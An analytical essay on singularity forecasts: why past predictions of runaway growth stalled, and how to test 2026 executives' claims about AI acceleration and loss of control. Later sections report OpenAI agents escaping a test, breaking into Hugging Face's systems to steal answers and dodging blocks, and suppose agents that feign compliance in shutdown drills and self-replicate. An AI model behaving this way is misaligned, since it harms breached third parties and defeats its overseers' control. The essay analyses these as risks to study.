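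"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" treats population growth as controllable and does not forecast an infinite population. It proposes what it jokingly calls a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. According to the paper, the exact level hardly matters. The hard part would be keeping it constant, which means halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions heavy taxes on larger families as one method that others had suggested.

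An uncontrolled process can slow down without anyone taking control of it. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily, yet nobody built a "peoplo-stat" to hold the world's population within chosen bounds. Some governments did intervene, and China limited many couples to one child from 1980 to 2015. In most countries, though, the birth rate fell because millions of couples made their own decisions.

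### Reading the date as a turning point

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, interprets both von Foerster's date and the one on Kurzweil's milestone chart as signs that an old pattern is about to end. He argues that von Foerster's date was really a sign that centuries of accelerating population growth would soon give way to something else, which began to happen within a few years.

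Korotayev got a date of 2029 from Kurzweil's milestones, and a list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently gives 2027, the same year as the population curve. The exponents are also nearly equal, at 1.003 for Kurzweil's list, 1.01 for Panov's and 0.99 for population. Korotayev had many objections to how the milestones in both lists were chosen and dated, but this agreement persuaded him that the pattern was real. In his view, the pace of change, like population growth, began to slow a few decades before these dates.

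The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both lists date from around 2000, so Kelly's objection to milestone charts applies to both. The date also depends on the method. Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from a similar series.

The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is also only the latest time the pattern can break. Population growth began to slow 63 years before that date. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the change to the last six decades and interprets it as a sign that people can avoid the doomsday.

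A growth formula can fail without growth being slower than it predicts. In the model of *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), von Foerster's hyperbola is an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak, and it fails as the predicted date approaches. The term it approximates grows faster than the approximation, so the model's full equation would reach infinity sooner.

Forecasts of what comes after the turning point also have problems. Yakovenko refitted the curve to data up to 2023, moved the date to 2030, and predicted that the population would peak that year at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. The population has apparently passed that figure already, although he used World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's. The UN expects growth to continue to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

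*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the end of hyperbolic growth in world output to 1973, about the same time as population growth stopped being hyperbolic. Alexander's *1960* (2019) suggests a common cause. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, whose inventions fed still more people. When wealth stopped producing larger families, it also stopped producing so many additional inventors. Alexander thinks AI might restore the feedback, because companies could then pay for AI systems that do research, without needing population growth. If he is right, the slowdown since the 1960s is poor evidence about what AI will do.

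### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress half a century before von Foerster. In a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* written in 1904, he measured progress by the useful power people got from coal. He thought this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He expected that, at that pace, every American who lived into 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

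In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Henry Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. He therefore expected an electrical phase of about 17 years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, with human thought reaching the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He allowed that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years, which would move the limit to around 2025.

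The calculation can't be a real law, because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17, which gives 17 years. But 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years.

The growth in power didn't last either. Ten doublings in a century would have multiplied it by 1,024, whereas world energy use rose roughly tenfold in the twentieth century. Better engines and lamps got a few times more useful work out of each unit of fuel, but Adams's forecast was still far too high. He had no explanation for why the phases should get shorter, so he couldn't have known what might stop them from shortening.

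Adams was less consistent about control. In an 1862 letter he wrote that people would one day invent engines "beyond" their strength to control, but by 1904 he was unsure. He wrote then that the human mind had always managed to react to new forces, but that now "it would need to jump". In 1905, forty years before the first atomic bombs, he correctly expected explosives to reach "cosmic violence".

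### The speed of travel

The novelist Robert Heinlein drew a similar curve in *Where To?* (1952). He saw no reason for human progress to level off and expected at least eight times as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty. One of his forecasts for 2000 was that people would routinely travel at a thousand miles an hour, for a cent a mile.

Speed records seemed for a while to support predictions of runaway acceleration. In 1947 the test pilot Chuck Yeager flew at about 1,100 kilometres an hour, and in 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000. The record had doubled about every four years, and at that rate people would reach the speed of light in the early 2030s. Nobody has travelled much faster than the Apollo 10 crew since then. Airliners still cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of the first big jets, and passengers have had nothing faster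 since Concorde retired in 2003.

Travel speed is far below its physical limit, since light is about 27,000 times as fast as Apollo 10. But passengers gain less from each doubling of speed and pay more for it. A flight of 6,000 kilometres takes 6 hours and 40 minutes at 900 kilometres an hour. Doubling the speed saves 3 hours and 20 minutes, the next doubling saves 1 hour and 40 minutes, and the one after that saves 50 minutes. Each doubling quadruples the energy needed to bring the aircraft up to speed. A passenger who also has to spend two hours at the airport will not pay much to save another 50 minutes.

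### Cheap and abundant nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He may have been thinking of fusion, which still doesn't supply power commercially. But in the early 1970s the commission also expected the United States to have about a thousand fission reactors by 2000, and the country had 104.

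The forecast seemed reasonable at the time because American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years, and utilities were ordering dozens of reactors. After the oil shock of 1973, demand growth fell to 2 to 3 percent a year. Meanwhile, reactors took longer to build, interest rates rose, and new safety rules required expensive changes to plants already under construction. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

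Elsewhere, people deliberately chose whether to use nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted against starting up a finished nuclear plant, and it never produced power. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. France kept building through the 1980s and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. The physics was the same in all these countries, so costs and politics must explain most of the difference.

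### Self-replicating machines and "gray goo"

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described a much faster runaway in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a machine of molecular size that could build a copy of itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be about 69 billion (2³⁶) machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw materials first. Drexler warned that machines able to feed on living things might spread too fast for anyone to stop, at least if people had not prepared. Others had already named this danger "gray goo".

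Nobody has built a molecular machine that can copy itself. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, because mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules with tiny machines. Cells show that copying at this scale is possible, but also that it doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. Bacteria that kept doubling every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but they run out of food first.

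In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. A factory with its machines fixed in place would be more efficient and easier to control, so a company would have no commercial reason to build the dangerous kind. The runaway has therefore never started, and its short doubling time is irrelevant until somebody builds the first such machine.

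Drexler described what could happen if people built replicators without precautions. No one has built any, so the absence of a runaway is weak evidence against his claim.

### Early dates for machine intelligence

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built by the end of the century.

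In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. A computer beat the world chess champion the next year. People had posed the algebra problem, but the program fulfilled at least the part of Simon and Newell's mathematics prediction about proving a theorem. That part and their chess prediction were both nearly thirty years too early. Simon's forecast about work failed outright, since by 1985 machines could do only a small part of what people did.

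Early programs solved problems mostly by searching through possibilities, whose number grows enormously as the search goes deeper. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means examining more than 2 trillion. A computer has to become 35 times as fast to search one move further, so rapid growth in computing power brought slow progress for decades.

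The programs also contributed nothing to the design of their successors, so the feedback in Good's argument was missing. This explains why there was no explosion in the twentieth century, but the argument remains untested because nobody has built the first ultraintelligent machine.

Later forecasters kept naming similar intervals. For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to be exciting, but the forecaster may have retired by then.

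### Why the growth stopped

| Forecast | What it predicted | Main reason it failed or stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite population (1960) | Speed; people could still take control | Feedback reversed as families became richer |
| Adams's phases (1904–1909) | Speed; loss of control only in the earlier letter | No known feedback behind the dates |
| Heinlein on travel (1952) | Speed | Cost and lack of demand |
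| Nuclear power (1954 to early 1970s) | Speed, with people in control | Cost, lack of demand and deliberate choice |
| Gray goo (1986) | Speed and loss of control, without preparation | Missing feedback, because nobody built a replicator |
| Simon and Newell on AI (1958, 1965) | Speed | Harder problems than expected and missing feedback |
| Good on AI (1965) | Speed; control was a condition for benefit | Missing feedback, because nobody built the first machine |

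None of these trends stopped because it had reached an absolute physical limit. Travel speeds stalled at a tiny fraction of the speed of light, and population growth slowed while every country's population could still have grown faster. Physical limits are the most common argument against runaway growth, and they do rule out infinite growth, but physics mattered in these cases mainly by making each further step more expensive. Anyone predicting when a trend will slow should therefore look at who is paying for the next doubling and what they will get for it.

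Missing or broken feedback explains more of the failures than any other cause, and it is also the cause most likely to change. Simon's programs couldn't help design better programs, whereas AI models now write most of the code at one of the companies that build them. This doesn't make the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself, but the reason Good's explosion didn't happen in 1980 no longer applies in the same way.

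When people deliberately stop a trend, this is evidence that they could control it, but not that it would have slowed on its own. Austria's referendum therefore supports the view that a country can refuse a technology, as do the moratoria and bans described earlier, but it doesn't show how fast nuclear power could have grown. Most of the American utilities that cancelled orders did so because the plants no longer made economic sense, so their decisions do count against the forecast of rapid growth.

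Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. The Week reports that the population forecast was cited in a 1971 US Supreme Court abortion case as proof that the government had no compelling reason to favour growth. One citation will not have changed the world's birth rate, but in general, a forecaster whose warning leads people to prevent the predicted outcome will be counted as wrong even if the warning was sound.

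### How far to trust the record

A list of predictions chosen because they failed can't show how often such predictions fail. Measuring that rate would require collecting all forecasts of rapid growth from some period, including the less dramatic ones that came true. People remember the wrong prediction of a gray goo catastrophe better than Gordon Moore's correct forecast of what chips would be like in 1975, because a catastrophe makes a better story.

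Forecasts that growth will end have a poor record too. Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s expected chip makers to struggle to shrink features below about a micrometre, because they thought light could not print much finer patterns. Chip makers have since printed features many times smaller. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and an Nvidia processor of 2024 had 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon joined together, which works out to an average of one doubling every two years. The International Energy Agency also underestimated the growth of solar power year after year.

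The same has happened with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a good forecasting record, examined recent test results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) and concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Test scores don't directly measure useful work, but the experts were forecasting the scores themselves and still guessed too low. So Simon's mistake is no reason to assume that today's experts are too optimistic.

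Growth has also changed pace several times. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson describes history as a series of periods of steady growth, separated by sudden jumps to a faster rate. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years with modern industry. Farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry then multiplied that rate by almost 70. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

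The two jumps show that growth can speed up suddenly, though they are far too few to establish a rule, and the older population figures are guesses rather than counts. By Yakovenko's estimate, the world's population began to grow about four times as fast around 1700. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated the earlier trend would have predicted about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number.

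An enthusiast could have made an equally large mistake. Birchenall considers an observer in 200 BCE who, extrapolating the growth that followed the invention of farming, would have expected today's population by about the year 1000. Both forecasters would have used the best record available and missed a change in the conditions that produced it. Past failures are therefore more useful for showing what to check in a new forecast of runaway growth than for estimating its odds. The things to check are whether the feedback exists yet, whether it still works at the next level, and who will pay for it.

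These cases provide very little evidence about whether people could control runaway growth, because none involved people trying to control growth as fast as the forecaster expected. Most of the forecasters never claimed that people would lose control. Drexler claimed they would under certain conditions, but the machines he described don't exist. It is too early to count Vinge's claim, because he gave the event until 2030.

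## How to tell the prediction from a claim of rapid progress

People who say the singularity has begun may mean that technology is improving fast, that it is improving faster and faster, or that nobody can control it any longer. The table shows what to expect in each case, for a particular group trying to control a particular outcome.

| | Rapid progress | Accelerating progress | Acceleration beyond control |
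|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | Short but roughly constant | Each shorter than the last | Each shorter than the last |
| Response times | If fast enough now, fast enough later | Fast enough now, but perhaps not later | Already too slow, with no way to speed up in time |
| Attempted interventions | Can succeed | Can succeed, more easily early than late | Fail, though they would have worked at a slower pace |
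| Reversal | Depends on the technology | Depends on the technology | Impossible for this group |

Someone can therefore believe that AI is improving at a rising rate and still expect a ban to work. The speed of a change may also have little to do with whether people can reverse it. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic program in an afternoon, but it can't undo operations that surgeons performed because of its diagnoses.

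### Observations that would decide between the claims

Several doublings in a row on the same tests, each taking clearly less time than the one before, would be evidence of acceleration and not just of rapid progress. Product launch dates are a poor substitute. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* cites Forbes figures showing that 444 days passed between Anthropic's releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, then 186 before its next frontier model and 73 before the one after that. This pattern resembles Vinge's ever shorter intervals, but a company that releases an improvement in six instalments instead of one cuts the gap between launches to a sixth without improving its models any faster.

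To find out whether people have lost control, somebody has to try to exercise it. If a company orders its agents to stop and they are still running a month later on other people's machines, the company has lost control of them. If they stop, the company has kept control in that test, but agents that recognised a drill might comply with it and resist later.

Blaming the failure on speed requires a further observation. Suppose a security team removes rogue agents from a network within a day in 2026, but can't do so in 2028 with the same staff and powers, because the agents now copy themselves faster than the team can find them. This would support the full prediction.

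In computer security, people can measure such response times. The security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed a failed login within 31 seconds, according to Shivam. An agent like that could make about 19 such corrections in the ten minutes a defender might take to read an alert, if each took as long. The defender can still win by fixing the weakness beforehand or using software that reacts as quickly.

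### What the executives of 2026 claimed

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made the earliest of the year's well-known statements. In January he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return" (LaPresse, 2026). A few weeks later, when AI agents had begun posting on a social network for bots, he wrote that these were "just the very early stages" (Fortune, 2026). In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity", and soon added that AI was "already superhuman at many things" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

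Being superhuman at many things is a level of ability, which doesn't imply acceleration or loss of control. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century. A "point of no return" is a stronger claim because it rules out reversal, but people can control things they can't reverse. For example, people can't undo the discovery of how to generate electricity, but an electrician can cut the power to a building. Musk named no attempt at control that had failed, and in September he supported Amodei's plan to pace AI.

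Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, chose his words more carefully. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", a line he had debated beforehand (Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). The phrase implies that the singularity has not yet arrived. At Stanford he said that people would recognise in ten years' time that these were the foothills, and that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, which would fit a century of change into a decade.

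Hassabis predicted very rapid progress and expected people to be able to respond. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he called for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace. He also thought society had only a few years to prepare, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

When OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," he was claiming rapid progress, perhaps with some acceleration. He named no quantity and no doubling time. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published a year earlier, more specifically described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which researchers used AI to build better AI. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not claim the process was fully automated. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected the effects to be "hugely positive".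 In November he proposed a limit on how capable AI systems may become, which makes sense only if somebody can still enforce one.

After the podcast, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of these executives had defined the term. Two later statements defined it.

### Stripe's letter

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors on 19 August that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They meant "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in how fast people start companies. Stripe (2026) reported that net revenue in the first half of the year was 41 percent higher than a year earlier, and free cash flow 43 percent higher. Its billing service grew by 71 percent.

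Revenue that grows by 41 percent a year doubles about every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. That is rapid, but showing acceleration would also require the previous year's revenue growth, which the founders did not give. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that payments on Stripe's platform rose by 34 percent in 2025, but that figure isn't comparable because revenue also depends on fees and other products.

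*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) gives better evidence of a change. Stripe told Kahn that sign-ups had risen by 50 percent in a year, its biggest jump ever, and that its service for setting up companies had handled more than twice as many as before. But Stripe's founders admitted that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, so its customers can speed up without the economy doing the same. Kahn also cites an analysis of US Census data that found one-person firms had increased by 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had hardly changed.

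The fastest growth in the letter was at OpenRouter, a company Stripe was buying. OpenRouter directs customers' requests to different AI models, and its traffic had grown by 9 percent a week since January. At that rate, traffic doubles every eight weeks and grows 88-fold in a year, but the growth rate itself does not rise.

The founders wrote that nobody could know in detail how AI would reshape the world. This was a claim about prediction, not a claim that anyone had lost control. They also told investors that every company would need "deft helmsmanship", which would be useless advice if nobody could control what happened.

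### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting on 17 October that "the singularity is here". He described it as a time when AI makes science and technology move so quickly that people find it hard to keep up. He said the most important implication was that progress would speed up in the coming years, in science as a whole as well as in AI (Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). His claim is about acceleration, mostly in the future. To define the term, he quoted Vinge on faster progress and on models that people must discard, but did not quote him on a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

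Clark's evidence was that AI had begun to contribute to research. It had helped to solve old problems in mathematics, design viruses and operate laboratory equipment, and Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These examples make faster science plausible, but several impressive results in one year don't establish a growth rate. In May, Clark had estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a 60 percent or greater chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028, so by his own account people were still part of the feedback loop.

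Jack Clark also presented an extreme scenario in which American output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*). That is roughly 9 percent a year, a rate that would double output in just under eight years. No large rich country has grown that fast in recent decades, but China's economy grew at about that pace for thirty years while its government stayed firmly in power.

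TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* reports that Clark said the technology remains under human control, despite the incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, but that only a few years were left to introduce safeguards. The day before, he had compared the development of AI to "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", but said that people could manage it if they took it seriously (Boston 25 News' *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026)). His claim that the singularity has begun is therefore about speed, and he warned about control as a future problem.

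### Replies from researchers

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and Shivam summarises their answers. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not believe that AI had reached the singularity and doubted that Altman believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity is Good's loop of machines designing better machines, that forecast puts it in the future.

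Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because present systems don't keep learning after their training. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives a similar reason for answering no. Bostrom also thought that people might cross into a singularity without noticing. He compared this to falling into a black hole, where "everything still seems the same as before" as you cross (The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). The comparison fits a change in how predictable the future is better than it fits a loss of control, because people can test whether they can still turn back by trying to.

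Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from people. He may be right, but that wouldn't guarantee that people could control them. The Slammer worm didn't want or learn anything, and it still infected most vulnerable machines before anyone could respond.

In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth said that feeling we are at a turning point is no evidence that we are, because people would feel that way at any point on an exponential curve. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft agreed that AI was slowly beginning to improve itself, but pointed out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. This kind of feedback therefore doesn't prove that progress will run away, because that depends on how strong the feedback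 is.

On the claim about control, Marcus wrote, "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," and he blamed greed for the fact that companies don't. In the terms used earlier, he considers AI uncontrolled in some respects but not uncontrollable.

In Shivam's account, only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman. He thought the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and the agents changed tactics whenever it blocked a route.

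Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had started the test, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the breach. Crowcroft called it incompetence. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of the AI was one part of a singularity, but that the agents had not set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves. OpenAI could also still shut them down.

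### Who had control of the agents

Barrat and his critics can all be partly right because they are describing different people's control over different things. OpenAI lost control of what its agents did but could still switch them off. Hugging Face could not, and for several days it failed to keep the agents out of its systems. Its customers could neither switch the agents off nor keep them out. The US government had the power to restrict such tests but had not used it, so the attack provides little evidence of how well a restriction would have worked.

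The same applies to the race between companies. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote in July that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (reported by Shivam). Russell said in February that the heads of the leading AI companies all want to disarm, but none can do it alone because investors would dismiss them (Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026)). He argued that governments can act together and have a duty to do so.

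A chief executive who would lose his job for stopping work can still order a halt, unlike a driver whose brakes have failed, and his engineers would probably carry it out before the board replaced him. But he can't keep the company halted, let alone its rivals. So "the companies can't stop" is true if it means that one executive can't end the race and keep his job, but false if it means that the machines would keep running against everyone's orders.

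### Response times in Brussels and in a laboratory

Groups also differ in how fast they can act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2026, about 63 months later. If the time horizons of AI models double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues estimated, they grow by a factor of 512 in 63 months (nine doublings).

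A laboratory can halt a training run within days, and OpenAI did so in September. The next table compares these delays with two others. According to OpenAI's technical report, the Hugging Face attack began on 11 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT under an existing privacy law in March 2023, four months after its release.

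| Response | Delay | Doublings at seven months each | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory halts a training run | 3 days | 0.01 | 1 percent |
| OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | 9 days | 0.04 | 3 percent |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 4 months | 0.6 | 49 percent |
| The EU gains powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | 9 | 512-fold |

By the delay limit given earlier, people correcting a deviation that doubles every seven months have at most ten months to respond. The laboratory and the Italian regulator responded well within this limit, while the EU took six times as long. OpenAI responded in nine days, which was fast enough relative to the growth of AI as a whole but far too slow to protect Hugging Face, because the attack was over by 13 July.

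The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU. The Commission's proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the delay was 44 months, or just over six doublings. The Commission can also now demand documents from a company or order it to withdraw a model without waiting for a new law, so its next response could take months instead of years.

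The harm from a delay also depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents is as useful for a strong model as for a weak one, but a rule with a fixed number in it soon becomes outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that negotiators agreed in December 2023. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds every year, a model just under the threshold in August 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 18 times as much computing power when the negotiators chose it. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly to keep up.

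### Inferring loss of control from speed or from one incident

Kahn describes a "feeling the technology is moving too fast to control or understand". Many people share that feeling, but it can't replace comparing the speed of a process with the speed of the response.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, more than half of it within five minutes, while automated programs sold to one another faster than any trader could follow. A safeguard arranged in advance at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which helped to end the fall. Prices soon steadied, and the index recovered most of its losses that afternoon. Regulators then extended similar pauses to individual shares. Neither the speed of the fall nor the fact that it happened was enough to show that nobody could control automated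 trading.

A single incident shows that control failed once, for one group, under particular conditions, but the attack on Hugging Face should still make people less confident about containing more capable agents. A series of incidents would reveal more, provided that people also count the opportunities for escape. If the number of agents in use rises tenfold and escapes rise from two a year to ten, each agent has become half as likely to escape, although society has five times as many escapes to deal with. It would be much stronger evidence of a loss of control if escapes per agent rose despite better defences, or if each escape took longer to end than the last.

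### Inferring safety from slow or levelling growth

AI could be dangerous even if it isn't accelerating, though people who doubt the acceleration sometimes conclude that there is little to worry about. Marcus thinks that superintelligence most likely won't arrive this decade, but that it could escape human control if safety research doesn't improve radically. Slow progress helps only if people use the extra time to prepare.

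Growth that levels off isn't necessarily safe, because the level it reaches may already be dangerous. The world's stock of nuclear warheads stopped growing in 1986 at around 70,000 and has since fallen to about 12,000. Those that remain could still kill hundreds of millions of people in a day.

One quantity can also level off while another keeps growing. Suppose AI models stopped improving tomorrow, but the number of agents that criminals run doubled every six months. After three years there would be 64 times as many. A bank that can handle ten attacks a day might not survive 640, and a chart of AI capabilities would be flat throughout.

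A low score is even weaker evidence of safety than a flat curve. According to Live Science, the best AI model had reached 30.2 percent in late July on a test of learning unfamiliar skills, on which people score close to 100 percent. Six weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on its standard set-up.
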